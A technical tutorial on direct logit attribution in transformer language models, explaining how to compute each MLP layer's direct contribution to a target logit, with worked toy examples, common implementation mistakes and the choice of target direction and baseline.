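# Measuring how much each MLP layer contributes to a target logit, and where the measurement misleads

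## How the outputs of a network's layers add up to a logit

Direct logit attribution (DLA) divides a language model's score for one possible next word among the parts of the network that produced it. It applies to transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, or feed-forward layers), which process each position in the text separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total, and the score depends only on that total. DLA can therefore assign each layer a share of the score with little more than a single run of the model. Interpreting these shares is harder than computing them, because layers also influence one another.

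### From a token to a prediction

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023), a study of how models recall facts, uses the example prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and then processes all the token positions in parallel. It predicts the token after the prompt at the last position, which here holds "of".

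For a sense of scale, nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, gives the dimensions of the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model: 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and a vector of 1,600 numbers at each position. That vector starts out as an embedding $e$, which the model looks up for the token (GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the position). Forty-eight blocks follow, each with one attention layer and one MLP layer. Block $\ell$ updates the vector in two steps:

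$$x_\ell^{\mathrm{mid}} = x_{\ell-1} + a_\ell, \qquad x_\ell = x_\ell^{\mathrm{mid}} + m_\ell, \qquad \text{starting from } x_0 = e.$$

The running vector $x$ is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe every layer as reading from the stream and writing its result back, and the vector that a layer adds is its write: $a_\ell$ for the attention layer, $m_\ell$ for the MLP layer. Attention computes its write from the streams at this position and all earlier ones. The MLP layer has only the stream at its own position to work with. Leaving out biases,

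$$m_\ell = W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\phi\big(W_{\mathrm{in}}\,N(x_\ell^{\mathrm{mid}})\big).$$

The matrix $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ maps the stream to the layer's neurons, a list of numbers typically four times as long as the stream. The non-linear function $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately, and $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ maps the result back to the size of the stream.

$N$ stands for a normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. In a pre-norm transformer, the usual design today, the layer reads a normalised copy of the stream but adds its output to the stream itself. This detail matters a good deal here. The original transformer of 2017 normalised the stream after every addition, so each normalisation rescaled everything that earlier layers had written. With pre-norm the writes pile up unaltered, and the final stream is a plain sum:

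$$r = e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_\ell + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} m_\ell .$$

In the largest GPT-2, that makes 97 vectors: one embedding, 48 attention writes and 48 MLP writes. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives the same sum without $e$, but the embedding must be included for the parts to add up to the model's own score.

The sum covers only one position. The sum for "of" does not include an MLP layer's output at "Colosseum", which can affect the answer only if a later attention layer moves it to "of".

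To turn $r$ into a prediction, the model normalises it one last time and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, its logit. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities:

$$\mathrm{logit}_t = u_t \cdot N(r), \qquad p_t = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{logit}_t)}{\sum_v \exp(\mathrm{logit}_v)} .$$

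Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7, so contributions that add up in logits do not add up in probabilities. Suppose "Italy" has a single rival token and both start with the same logit. Two writes that each add 2 to the logit of "Italy" contribute equally in logits, but the first raises its probability from 50% to 88% and the second only from 88% to 98%. *IG-Lens* (2026) aims to remove this limitation by dividing the credit differently.

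### The final normalisation

Two versions of $N$ are in common use. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm, originally to speed up training. For a stream with $d$ entries it computes

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(r) = \gamma \odot \frac{r - \mu(r)\mathbf{1}}{\sigma(r)} + \beta, \qquad \mu(r) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i} r_i, \qquad \sigma(r) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i} \big(r_i - \mu(r)\big)^2}.$$

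Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are vectors that the model learns in training. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper variant that drops the subtraction of the mean, and in the form that language models use it has no bias either:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(r) = \gamma \odot \frac{r}{\sigma(r)}, \qquad \sigma(r) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i} r_i^2}.$$

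Most of the layer norm's steps still allow the logit to be split into a sum. Subtracting the mean (centring) multiplies a vector by the fixed matrix $I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, so centring each write and adding the results gives the same vector as centring the total. The gain also multiplies by a fixed matrix, with $\gamma$ on its diagonal. The bias adds the same constant, $u_t\cdot\beta$, to a token's logit on every prompt, and this constant doesn't come from any layer. Elhage and colleagues used these facts to fold everything except the scaling into the neighbouring weights.

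Zhang and Sennrich point out that LayerNorm and RMSNorm coincide when the mean is zero, bias aside. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) shows when one can build the centring into earlier layers and replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm without changing a model's predictions. The choice between them therefore hardly matters for splitting a logit.

Dividing by the normalisation scale, $\sigma(r)$, is not linear, because the scale depends on the whole residual stream. Doubling the embedding and every layer's output would double the logits if the map were linear, but it also doubles the scale, so the logits stay the same.

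If we hold the scale fixed at its value from the intact run, the logit is a sum of one term per write, plus the bias, and an MLP layer's term is its direct contribution. However, removing a write also changes the scale, so the fixed value is no longer correct.

### Looking for the layer that produced the answer

An MLP layer cannot read from other positions, so what it adds at "of" depends only on its own weights and what the stream already contains there. A large write that favours "Italy" suggests, but does not prove, that the model looked up the fact in that layer. The additive form seems to offer a direct test, which is to compute one number per layer and see which is largest.

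Sources differ on how concentrated the contributions are. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) says that in factual recall the method often traces the vast majority of the correct token's "probability boost" to a single layer, though strictly the method divides logits. Chughtai and colleagues found the contributions more spread out in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Three types of attention head and the MLP layers all contributed to the correct answer, and most of these mechanisms could not have produced it alone. The MLP layers worked partly by raising many answers of the right kind at once, so a layer that adds a lot to the logit for "Italy" may also raise those for "Spain" and "France". A large contribution to one token's logit is therefore weak evidence that the layer holds that particular fact.

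Even if one layer did stand out, the terms of the sum would still not be independent. Each $m_\ell$ is a function of a stream that already contains all the earlier writes, so an early layer can affect the answer by changing what later layers write.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

A causal graph with three nodes helps separate these routes. A is what the MLP layer under study writes to the residual stream, B is everything that later layers write to it, and Y is the logit. An arrow runs from A to Y because the layer's output stays in the sum. Another runs from A to B because later layers read a stream that contains that output, and a third runs from B to Y.

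Researchers probe such a diagram by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero, with an average, or with its output on another input. Following the definitions of McGrath and colleagues, an ablation of A can affect Y in these senses:

- The total effect is the change in the logit when one replaces A and lets B respond.
- The direct effect is the change when one replaces A but holds B at the values it had in the intact run.
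- The indirect effect is the change when A keeps its original value on the arrow to Y, while B takes the values it would have had after the replacement.

Consider a toy example without normalisation, where the stream is a single number whose final value is the logit. The embedding supplies 1, an MLP layer adds 2, and a later layer adds half of its input, 1.5, so the logit is 4.5. If the MLP layer's output is set to zero, the later layer's input is 1 and it adds 0.5, so the logit drops to 1.5, a total effect of −3. If the later layer's output is held at 1.5 while the MLP layer's output is zero, the logit is 2.5, a direct effect of −2. If the MLP layer's 2 stays in the sum but the later layer adds only 0.5, the logit is 3.5, an indirect effect of −1. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the logit here is a plain sum. In a real model, dividing by the normalisation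 scale breaks this equality.

*Direct logit attribution*, a short note by Wendler (2024), uses "direct" and "indirect" slightly differently. It splits the logits, again without normalisation, into a direct term, which is the unembedding applied to a component's output, and an indirect term, which is the unembedding applied to the rest of the computation. The indirect term therefore includes what the later layers would have written regardless of the component's output. In the toy case, the later layer writes 1.5, of which only 1 depends on the MLP layer.

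The term "direct effect" is also used loosely. A layer's direct contribution is its own term in the sum, computed with the intact run's normalisation scale as the divisor. Its exact direct effect is the change in the logit when one subtracts the layer's write from the final stream, holds the later layers fixed and recomputes the normalisation. Without normalisation, the two would have the same size and opposite signs, since removing a helpful write lowers the logit. McGrath and colleagues fix the scale, so they report the direct contribution, but they call it a "direct effect", as do many other papers.

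The last MLP layer has no indirect route to the logit, because no layer comes after it. For every other MLP layer, the direct contribution leaves out any effect the layer has on the logit through later layers.

### Where the method comes from

The idea of unrolling a network into a sum is older than its use on language models. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers in which each block $f_i$ adds its output to its input. For three blocks,

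$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))\big).$$

The first block's output appears once by itself, which is its direct route, and again inside the arguments of $f_2$ and $f_3$. Since data can pass through each block or skip it, $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths, and deleting a block removes half of them. Veit and colleagues deleted single blocks from a trained network with 54 of them and saw no noticeable change in performance, apart from a modest drop at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting any layer of a conventional network without skip connections reduced its performance to chance.

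In the largest GPT-2, 94 layers come after the first MLP layer, so by the same count at least $2^{94}$ paths, about $2 \times 10^{28}$, lead from that layer's output to the final stream. Only one of them is direct. The count does not measure how much each path contributes. In the image network, paths through more than about 20 blocks contributed almost nothing to the gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights in training.

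The logit lens introduced the practice of reading the residual stream in terms of words. nostalgebraist took the stream partway through GPT-2, applied the model's final decoding step to it, skipping the remaining blocks, and found that the predictions often made sense. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the early prediction was "oreceptor", which later layers corrected to "oregressive". The logit lens decodes the running total up to some layer. Applying the same step to a single write gives direct logit attribution, and a May 2021 update to nostalgebraist's post already looked at attention and MLP layers separately.

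Later that year, Elhage and colleagues supplied the general framework, which treats the residual stream as a shared channel to which every layer adds its output. They analyzed only models with at most two layers, none of them MLP layers, and named the lack of progress on MLP layers as a major weakness of their work.

The method has since become routine. TransformerLens, a widely used software library, includes it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses it, as does *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies sign errors in mathematics. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) uses it to compare MLP layers in models that work on elliptic curves. Across 50 such models, the mean absolute contribution of the MLP in layer 1 was 3.2 times that of the MLP in layer 0, and the study then examined the neurons in layer 1's MLP.

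Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, show that direct contributions can add up correctly and still miss much of a component's effect on the logits. They studied how models learn arbitrary labels for sentences from examples in the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 blocks, the summed contributions matched the model's preference between two labels with an average error of 0.045 nats (the natural-logarithm unit, also used for logit differences). When they changed the prompt so that the other label became correct, the direct contributions of the attention heads that look up the label in the examples accounted for only about a quarter of the change in preference. Yet on a related set of prompts, copying the outputs of twenty of these heads from one version of the prompt into the other produced 60% of the change. About a third of that effect went straight to the logits,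 and later layers passed on the rest, with late MLP layers handling the largest share.

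## Computing each MLP layer's direct contribution

With the normalisation scale held at its value from the intact run, the logit of token $t$ is a plain sum:

$$\mathrm{logit}_t = \frac{w\cdot e}{\sigma(r)} + \sum_{\ell}\frac{w\cdot a_\ell}{\sigma(r)} + \sum_{\ell}\frac{w\cdot m_\ell}{\sigma(r)} + b_t, \qquad w = \gamma\odot u_t .$$

The vector $w$ is the target direction, which is the token's unembedding row multiplied entry by entry by the gain of the final normalisation. The constant $b_t$ collects the biases. The direct contribution of MLP layer $\ell$ is its own term in this sum, $c_\ell = w\cdot m_\ell/\sigma(r)$. One run of the model is enough to compute it for every layer:

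1. Run the model on the prompt. At the position that predicts the answer, store the embedding, every layer's write and the scale of the final normalisation.
2. Multiply the unembedding row of the chosen token by the gain to get $w$. To compare two tokens, use the difference between their rows.
3. Take the dot product of $w$ with each stored write.
4. Divide every result by the one stored scale.
5. Add the bias terms.
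6. Compare the total with the logit that the model itself produced.

LayerNorm requires subtracting the mean of each write's entries from that write before step 3. The bias term $b_t$ then includes $u_t\cdot\beta$, and some models add a separate unembedding bias. With RMSNorm and no unembedding bias, $b_t$ is zero. Implementations also add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, so storing the scale is safer than recomputing it.

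Step 6 catches many mistakes. Gao and Gao's sums differed from the model's own preference by an average of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B, another open model. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the parts add up to 0.04 logits more than the true difference of 4.31. Rounding can produce errors of about this size. Gao and Gao ran their models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart.

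*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses the same fixed-scale formula and describes the reconstruction as approximate. If all the terms are present, though, the sum is exact up to rounding. Each term only approximates how much the logit would drop without that layer.

A correct sum is also no evidence about how the model works, since the identity would hold even in an untrained network with random weights. Gao and Gao use the sum only to check their accounting.

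### A toy stream, and a common mistake

Consider a stream with four entries, an RMSNorm whose gains all equal 1, and no attention layers or biases. The embedding is $e=(0,3,0,0)$, and two MLP layers write $m_1=(4,0,0,0)$ and $m_2=(0,0,12,0)$. The target direction is $w=(1,0,0,0)$. The final stream is $r=(4,3,12,0)$, so

$$\sigma(r)=\sqrt{\tfrac{16+9+144+0}{4}}=6.5, \qquad \mathrm{logit}=\frac{4}{6.5}\approx 0.615 .$$

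| Vector | Dot product with $w$ | Divided by 6.5 | Its own scale | Divided by its own scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e$ | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| $m_1$ | 4 | 0.615 | 2 | 2.0 |
| $m_2$ | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Sum of the parts | 4 | 0.615 | | 2.0 |

The first MLP layer's direct contribution equals the whole logit. The second layer's output vector is three times as long, but its direct contribution is zero because the vector is perpendicular to the target direction. Removing that vector would still change the normalization scale, and therefore the logit.

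The last column shows the result of a common mistake, passing each write separately through the final normalisation, which is available in code as a ready-made function. Each write is then divided by its own scale, which gives $m_1$ a value of 2.0, more than three times the actual logit. This also removes information about the write's size, so the value measures only how well the write lines up with the target. If the first layer had written $(0.04,0,0,0)$, its own scale would have been 0.02 and its value still 2.0, while its direct contribution would have been less than 0.01.

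Leaving out the scale does less harm. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* writes the sum without any normalisation. On a single prompt, this doesn't change the order of the layers, because the scale divides every term by the same number. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) makes the same point about attention heads. Averaging over prompts can change the order, however. Suppose the scale is 5 on one prompt and 20 on another. Layer A has a dot product of 10 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, and layer B has 0 and 20. Without the scale, B's average is twice A's (10 against 5). With it, A's average is twice B's (1 against 0.5). Real prompts may differ much less than this. Chughtai and colleagues report that the size of the stream varies only slightly between their prompts.

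The gain multiplies each entry by a different number, so leaving it out can reorder the layers even on one prompt.

### Software support

The TransformerLens library handles the scale correctly by default. In the code listed in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), `decompose_resid` collects the writes and `logit_attrs` turns them into contributions. `logit_attrs` calls `apply_ln_to_stack`, which divides all the writes by one stored scale because, according to the documentation, the scale applies to the whole stream. The library recomputes the normalisation for each vector only in the logit lens, where every vector is a running total rather than a single write.

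The library's function divides by the scale but does not multiply by the gain, so the user has to load the model with the option `fold_ln`, which builds the gain into the unembedding. The user also has to select the right position, which the library's own introductory example fails to do. The example looks for the attention layer that contributes most to " road" after "Why did the chicken cross the", in a tiny model with eight layers. The result is a grid of 10 components (two embeddings and eight attention layers) by 7 positions. The example finds that the largest of these 70 values has index 5, then looks up index 5 in the list of 10 component names, which gives the attention layer numbered 3. But index 5 in the grid is the token embedding at the sixth position. The example therefore names the wrong component, and the value comes from a position that does not predict " road".

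### Where to read the write in other architectures

The write is the vector that enters the sum, which in some models is not the vector that comes out of the MLP layer's last matrix. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the open model OLMo 2, gives the update as

$$h_{\mathrm{out}} = h + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{MLP}(h)).$$

OLMo 2 normalises the layer's output but not its input. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on its models of that name, describes an RMSNorm on both the input and output of every attention and MLP layer. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) writes this as $x + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(f(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)))$. Gemma 3 also has norms after its attention and MLP layers, according to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026). In all these models, $m_\ell$ is the output of the norm that follows the MLP layer, so one has to store it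 after that norm.

The label "post-norm" can be confusing. *LayerRoPE* (2026) points out that OLMo 2, unlike the original transformer, normalises each branch's output before adding it to the stream, so the final stream is still a plain sum of writes.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes an error caused by reading outputs before the output norm. Reblitz-Richardson measured, partway through OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, how much each component wrote along a direction associated with refusing requests. Before the output norm, the contributions added up to 3.05 times the stream's actual value along that direction. The study's original check missed this because it only required the sum to be at least 90% of the actual value. Rescaling each contribution by the output norm brought the ratio to 0.9999 and raised the MLP layers' share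 from 0.23 to 0.384. Each layer has its own output norm, so skipping the norms misstates layers by different factors and distorts comparisons between components. Reblitz-Richardson now requires the ratio to lie between 0.90 and 1.10.

Some models also bend the logits after the unembedding. Gemma 2 passes each final logit $o$ through

$$30\,\tanh(o/30),$$

which keeps it between −30 and 30. The contributions add up to the raw logit $o$, so the sum check has to use the value before the cap. No such sum survives the cap itself. Two raw logits of 42 and 40 become about 26.6 and 26.1, so a gap of 2 shrinks to 0.46. Raw logits of 12 and 10 become 11.4 and 9.6, and the same gap shrinks only to 1.75. Adding the same amount to every raw logit can therefore change the model's probabilities, which it could not do without the cap. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) notes this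 loss of symmetry.

In practice, raw logits can fall in the strongly curved part of the function. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared pairs of internal states in Gemma 2 on 57 tasks. Halfway between the two states, the raw logits of the candidate answers had a median size of 42, or 1.4 times the cap. At that size, increasing the raw logit by 1 increases the capped logit by only about 0.22.

#### Several residual streams

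Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, developed a version that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adopts for models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The state $X$ is a matrix with one row per stream, and layer $i$ updates it as follows:

$$X_{i+1} = B_i X_i + C_i\,F_i(A_i X_i).$$

$A_i$ combines the streams into one input for the layer $F_i$. $C_i$ distributes the layer's output over the streams, and $B_i$ mixes what the streams already contain. A write therefore passes through all the later mixing matrices, and what remains of it in the final state $X_L$ is

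$$B_{L-1}\cdots B_{i+1}\,C_i\,F_i(A_i X_i).$$

The model recomputes the three matrices for each input, so to attribute a logit, one has to store them during the run and hold them fixed, as with the normalisation scale. One must also account for the step that merges the streams into a single vector for the unembedding.

In Xie and colleagues' version, each column of $B_i$ sums to 1, so mixing moves a write between streams without changing its total. If the merging step weights every stream equally, only $C_i$ affects the layer's contribution, not the later mixing. Otherwise, the contribution also depends on which streams the write ends up in.

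In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained an open model of this type with 781 million parameters and four streams. They point out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. The streams in their model were not interchangeable. After they set streams 0 and 1 to zero, restoring only stream 0 undid 84% of the change in the model's predictions on average, and restoring only stream 1 undid 59%.

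### From layers to neurons

An MLP layer's contribution splits further, because its output is itself a sum. Let $h_n$ be the activation of neuron $n$ and $v_n$ the corresponding column of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$. Then

$$m_\ell = b_{\mathrm{out}} + \sum_n h_n v_n, \qquad c_{\ell,n} = h_n\,\frac{w\cdot v_n}{\sigma(r)} .$$

The readout weight $w\cdot v_n$ depends only on the model's weights and the chosen target, while the activation depends on the prompt. The neurons' contributions and the small term from $b_{\mathrm{out}}$ add up to the layer's contribution. The same split works for the gated MLP layers of many current models, which compute $h_n$ as a product of two numbers but still multiply it by a fixed vector. (With LayerNorm, one again subtracts the mean of each $v_n$ first.)

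If the model normalises the layer's output, each neuron's vector must be rescaled in the same way, using the output norm's gain and the scale computed from the layer's entire output. TransformerLens's neuron functions multiply activations by output weights without applying the output norm, so the user has to add this step.

A layer's total can hide a lot of activity. Two neurons that contribute 5 and −4.8 make a layer look nearly idle at 0.2.

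*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) measured the contribution of each neuron in MLP layer 10 of GPT-2 without applying the final normalisation. As a check, it repeated the measurement for the three most important neurons with the normalisation in place, altering only their direct path to the logits. The pattern was essentially the same and only the magnitudes differed, as expected when the missing factor is mostly a shared scale.

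### Two comparisons between layers

The first example is gemma-2b, an 18-block model from the first Gemma generation. On the prompt "7+2=" it correctly predicts 9. Splitting the logits of all ten digits by layer shows that only MLP layer 16 raises 9 well above the other digits.

The layer has 16,384 neurons. Most are inactive on this prompt, and a small number account for most of the layer's activity. One separates odd digits from even ones, another favours 7, and a third suppresses 7. None strongly predicts 9, but their combined contribution is highest for 9.

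We can't conclude from these contributions that layer 16 does the addition. Earlier layers could have computed the sum and stored it in a form that the unembedding cannot decode, leaving layer 16 to translate it into a digit. The contributions would look the same either way. The comparison also covers only one prompt, and no ablation tested whether the model still answers 9 without layer 16.

The second example covers many more runs. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* trained 50 small transformers to classify elliptic curves, a type of equation studied in number theory, as rank 0 or rank 1. Each model has two layers, numbered 0 and 1, and each layer has four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. The target is the rank-0 score minus the rank-1 score. The layer-1 MLP's mean absolute contribution is 3.2 times that of the layer-0 MLP and 7.5 times that of an individual attention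 head.

The comparison between the two MLP layers is uneven because the ratio of 3.2 leaves out effects that pass through layer 1, which only the layer-0 MLP can have. The comparison with the heads depends on whether they are counted individually or together. There are eight heads, so if 7.5 is the ratio to an average head, their absolute contributions add up to slightly more than the MLP's. The study nevertheless attributes less than 15% of the variance in the score to the heads together.

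These two results are compatible, because a mean absolute contribution and a share of the variance measure different things. A layer that added 5 to the score of every curve would have a large mean absolute contribution and would not help to tell the classes apart. (The formula printed in the study also has no scale, embedding or bias term. If the models normalise before the readout, the missing scale could affect averages over curves.)

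Neurons with large readout weights can be of little use for separating classes, as the layer-1 MLP shows. The study ranked that layer's neurons by the size of their readout weights and used the direct contributions of the top few to separate rank-0 curves from rank-1 curves. With the top five neurons, a random rank-0 curve scored higher than a random rank-1 curve about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Adding the sixth raised this to 88%. None of the ten neurons with the largest readout weights was among the 100 whose activations differed most between the classes.

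The study also identified the 20 neurons that best separate the classes. Their total contribution averages 9.71 for rank-0 curves and 1.19 for rank-1 curves. Both averages are positive, so measured from zero, these neurons favour rank 0 even on rank-1 curves, where other terms must outweigh them for the model to answer correctly. Measured from the midpoint of the two averages, 5.45, they favour the right answer in both classes.

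## Choosing the target direction and the baseline

The ranking of layers depends on the target direction and on the baseline, the reference point for measuring a contribution. Both choices matter because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yu, 2023) gives an example with three tokens, in which logits of 1, 2 and 3 produce probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%, and so do logits of 6, 7 and 8.

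A layer can make a large contribution to a logit without affecting the prediction. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens: the target, a rival and two others. Layer A adds 5 to every logit. Layer B adds 2 to the target's logit, subtracts 1 from the rival's and does not change the other two. A contributes more than B to the target's raw logit, but only B changes the probabilities.

### Four possible targets

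Let $z_v$ be the logit of token $v$, $t$ the target, $f$ the rival and $V$ the size of the vocabulary.

| Target | Formula | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | $z_t$ | 5 | 2 |
| Centred logit | $z_t-\frac{1}{V}\sum_v z_v$ | 0 | 1.75 |
| Logit difference | $z_t-z_f$ | 0 | 3 |
| Log-probability | $z_t-\log\sum_v e^{z_v}$ | 0 | depends on the other writes |

With the normalisation scale fixed, the first three are linear in the writes, so each has its own target direction. *Sparse Readout Prism* uses a general form that covers all of them, a weighted sum of unembedding rows. With the gain included, it is

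$$w=\gamma\odot\sum_v \alpha_v u_v .$$

The raw logit has weights $\alpha_t=1$ and zero elsewhere. The difference also has $\alpha_f=-1$, and the centred logit subtracts $1/V$ from each of the raw logit's weights. The weights of the difference and the centred logit sum to zero, so a shift shared by all logits cancels out. It does not cancel in the raw logit.

The raw logit measures only how much a layer added to the token's score. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) reports that raw target logits in GPT-2 are around −100, so the contributions have to add up to about −100 even for a token that the model favours. This hurt the results of AttnLRP, a method that divides an output score among the input tokens. When Chen and colleagues tested its rankings by removing tokens in order of importance, the rankings passed on only 6% of sentences with the raw logit and on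 99% with the centred logit. Random rankings pass on about half.

The centred logit measures how far a layer raises the target above the vocabulary's average. This centring is separate from the one inside LayerNorm. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, centre all logits before measuring how they respond to ablation, so that shifts shared by all tokens do not count. Chen and colleagues describe the centred contribution as how much a component raises the target's probability, but this is only roughly true, because the average weights every token equally. If a layer lowers the logits of half the vocabulary by 4, and those tokens were all very unlikely already, the target's centred logit rises by 2 even though its probability barely changes.

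A logit difference is a suitable target for explaining why the model prefers one token to another. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "A report about the Impressionists", after which GPT-2 Small assigns 2.2% to "has" and 0.1% to "have". The ratio is 22 and the logit difference is 3.1. Splitting the 3.1 among layers can show what favours the singular verb, but not why the model gives almost 98% of the probability to other words.

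The log-probability is closest to what the model is trained to maximise, but its second term mixes all the logits together. In the four-token example, if every logit starts at 0, layer B raises the target's log-probability by 1.11 (from 25% to 76%). If the target starts at 4 and the others at 0, the same write adds only 0.05 (from 95% to 99%). One can replace the log-probability with its linear approximation at the final logits, which gives the direction

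$$w=\gamma\odot\Big(u_t-\sum_v p_v u_v\Big).$$

This resembles centring, except that likely tokens count for more. If only the target and one rival are plausible, the direction reduces to $(1-p_t)$ times that of the logit difference, so the layers rank in the same order on a single prompt with either direction. Averages over prompts can differ, because the factor is 0.5 when $p_t$ is 0.5 and 0.01 when $p_t$ is 0.99.

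Yu avoids the approximation by scoring each layer by how much the log-probability rises when the layer's output is added to the residual stream it received. These scores add up exactly, but each one depends on what earlier layers have already written to the stream. *IG-Lens* does something similar with probabilities, defining each layer's share as a path integral that equals the difference between two successive logit-lens probabilities. In one answer by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, layer 12 gets 0.96 of the probability of "capital". That figure covers everything up to layer 12 because the example's list of layers starts there. It also does not separate MLP from attention.

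Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much attributions to input tokens depend on the choice of score. On 120 questions for the open model OLMoE-1B-7B, prompt tokens ranked by their attributions for the logit and for the log-probability had a rank correlation of only 0.57. The rank correlation between log-probability and probability attributions was 0.47. Nguyen's method uses gradients through the whole network, so these figures may not apply to the direct contributions of layers.

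### Which rival?

In a 16-layer model, Yu compared the logits of several cities after "The capital of France is". Attention layers 12–15 did most to separate "Paris" from "London". In the upper layers, MLP layers 11–13 did most to separate "Paris" from "Bordeaux". London is a capital outside France and Bordeaux a French city that is not the capital, so the two comparisons test different pieces of knowledge. Someone who looked only at the first might conclude that the MLP layers hardly matter. (This is a single prompt, so the layer numbers themselves mean little.)

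Subtracting a rival token's logit from the target's cancels whatever a layer adds equally to both. Chughtai and colleagues found that MLP layers raise the logits of many countries at once. Most of that effect would cancel in the difference between "Italy" and "Spain", but it would remain in the difference between "Italy" and an unrelated word such as "banana".

A logit difference also gives the same score to a layer that adds 3 to the target and a layer that takes 3 from the rival. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses raw logits to distinguish components that promote an answer from those that inhibit it. But the target's logit alone misses suppression of the rival, such as layer B's −1. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) acknowledges that its logit-based method misses suppressive mechanisms. A better solution is to report the centred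 contributions to the target and to the rival side by side. Subtracting the rival's from the target's still gives the logit difference.

Sometimes the contrast is between groups of words. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studies plural against singular verbs with

$$(z_{\text{are}}+z_{\text{were}})-(z_{\text{is}}+z_{\text{was}}).$$

This splits exactly into layers, but a word the model would almost never use counts as much as a likely one. The study also uses $\log(e^{z_{\text{are}}}+e^{z_{\text{were}}})-\log(e^{z_{\text{is}}}+e^{z_{\text{was}}})$, which better reflects how the words compete for probability but is no longer linear. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared similar options for words for living and non-living things. It settled on the average logit difference over the full sets, which was stable across models and avoided the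 compressed range of probability differences.

### Measuring from zero or from the average

The direct contribution as defined so far measures a layer from zero, as if the alternative were a layer that writes nothing. A layer then gets credit for whatever it writes on every prompt, such as a general preference for frequent tokens. To isolate what is specific to the prompt, one can subtract the layer's average write $\bar m_\ell$ over a set of reference prompts:

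$$\frac{w\cdot(m_\ell-\bar m_\ell)}{\sigma(r)} .$$

Suppose layer C adds 4.2 to the centred logit of "the" on this prompt, but its average write would add 4.0. Layer D adds 1.5, and its average write would add nothing. C contributes more than D when measured from zero (4.2 versus 1.5), but less when measured from each layer's average write (0.2 versus 1.5). The average writes still contribute to the logit, so the sum check must add them back as a separate term.

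Bias terms are the simplest constant writes. An MLP layer's output bias is the same on every prompt, so subtracting the average removes it. Chen and colleagues drop the biases of attention and MLP layers because these carry no information about the input, but this doesn't remove the contribution of neurons that are active on every prompt.

Biases added after the last layer are not part of any layer's contribution. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) shows that an output bias multiplies the context-dependent prediction by a fixed distribution, and token frequencies are a natural choice for that distribution. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that biases in the final prediction step of GPT-2 and BERT adjust predictions for word frequency. Many newer models have no such biases, so any constant preference for frequent tokens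 must come from the embedding and the layers. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) studies a direction in the final, normalised stream that encodes this preference.

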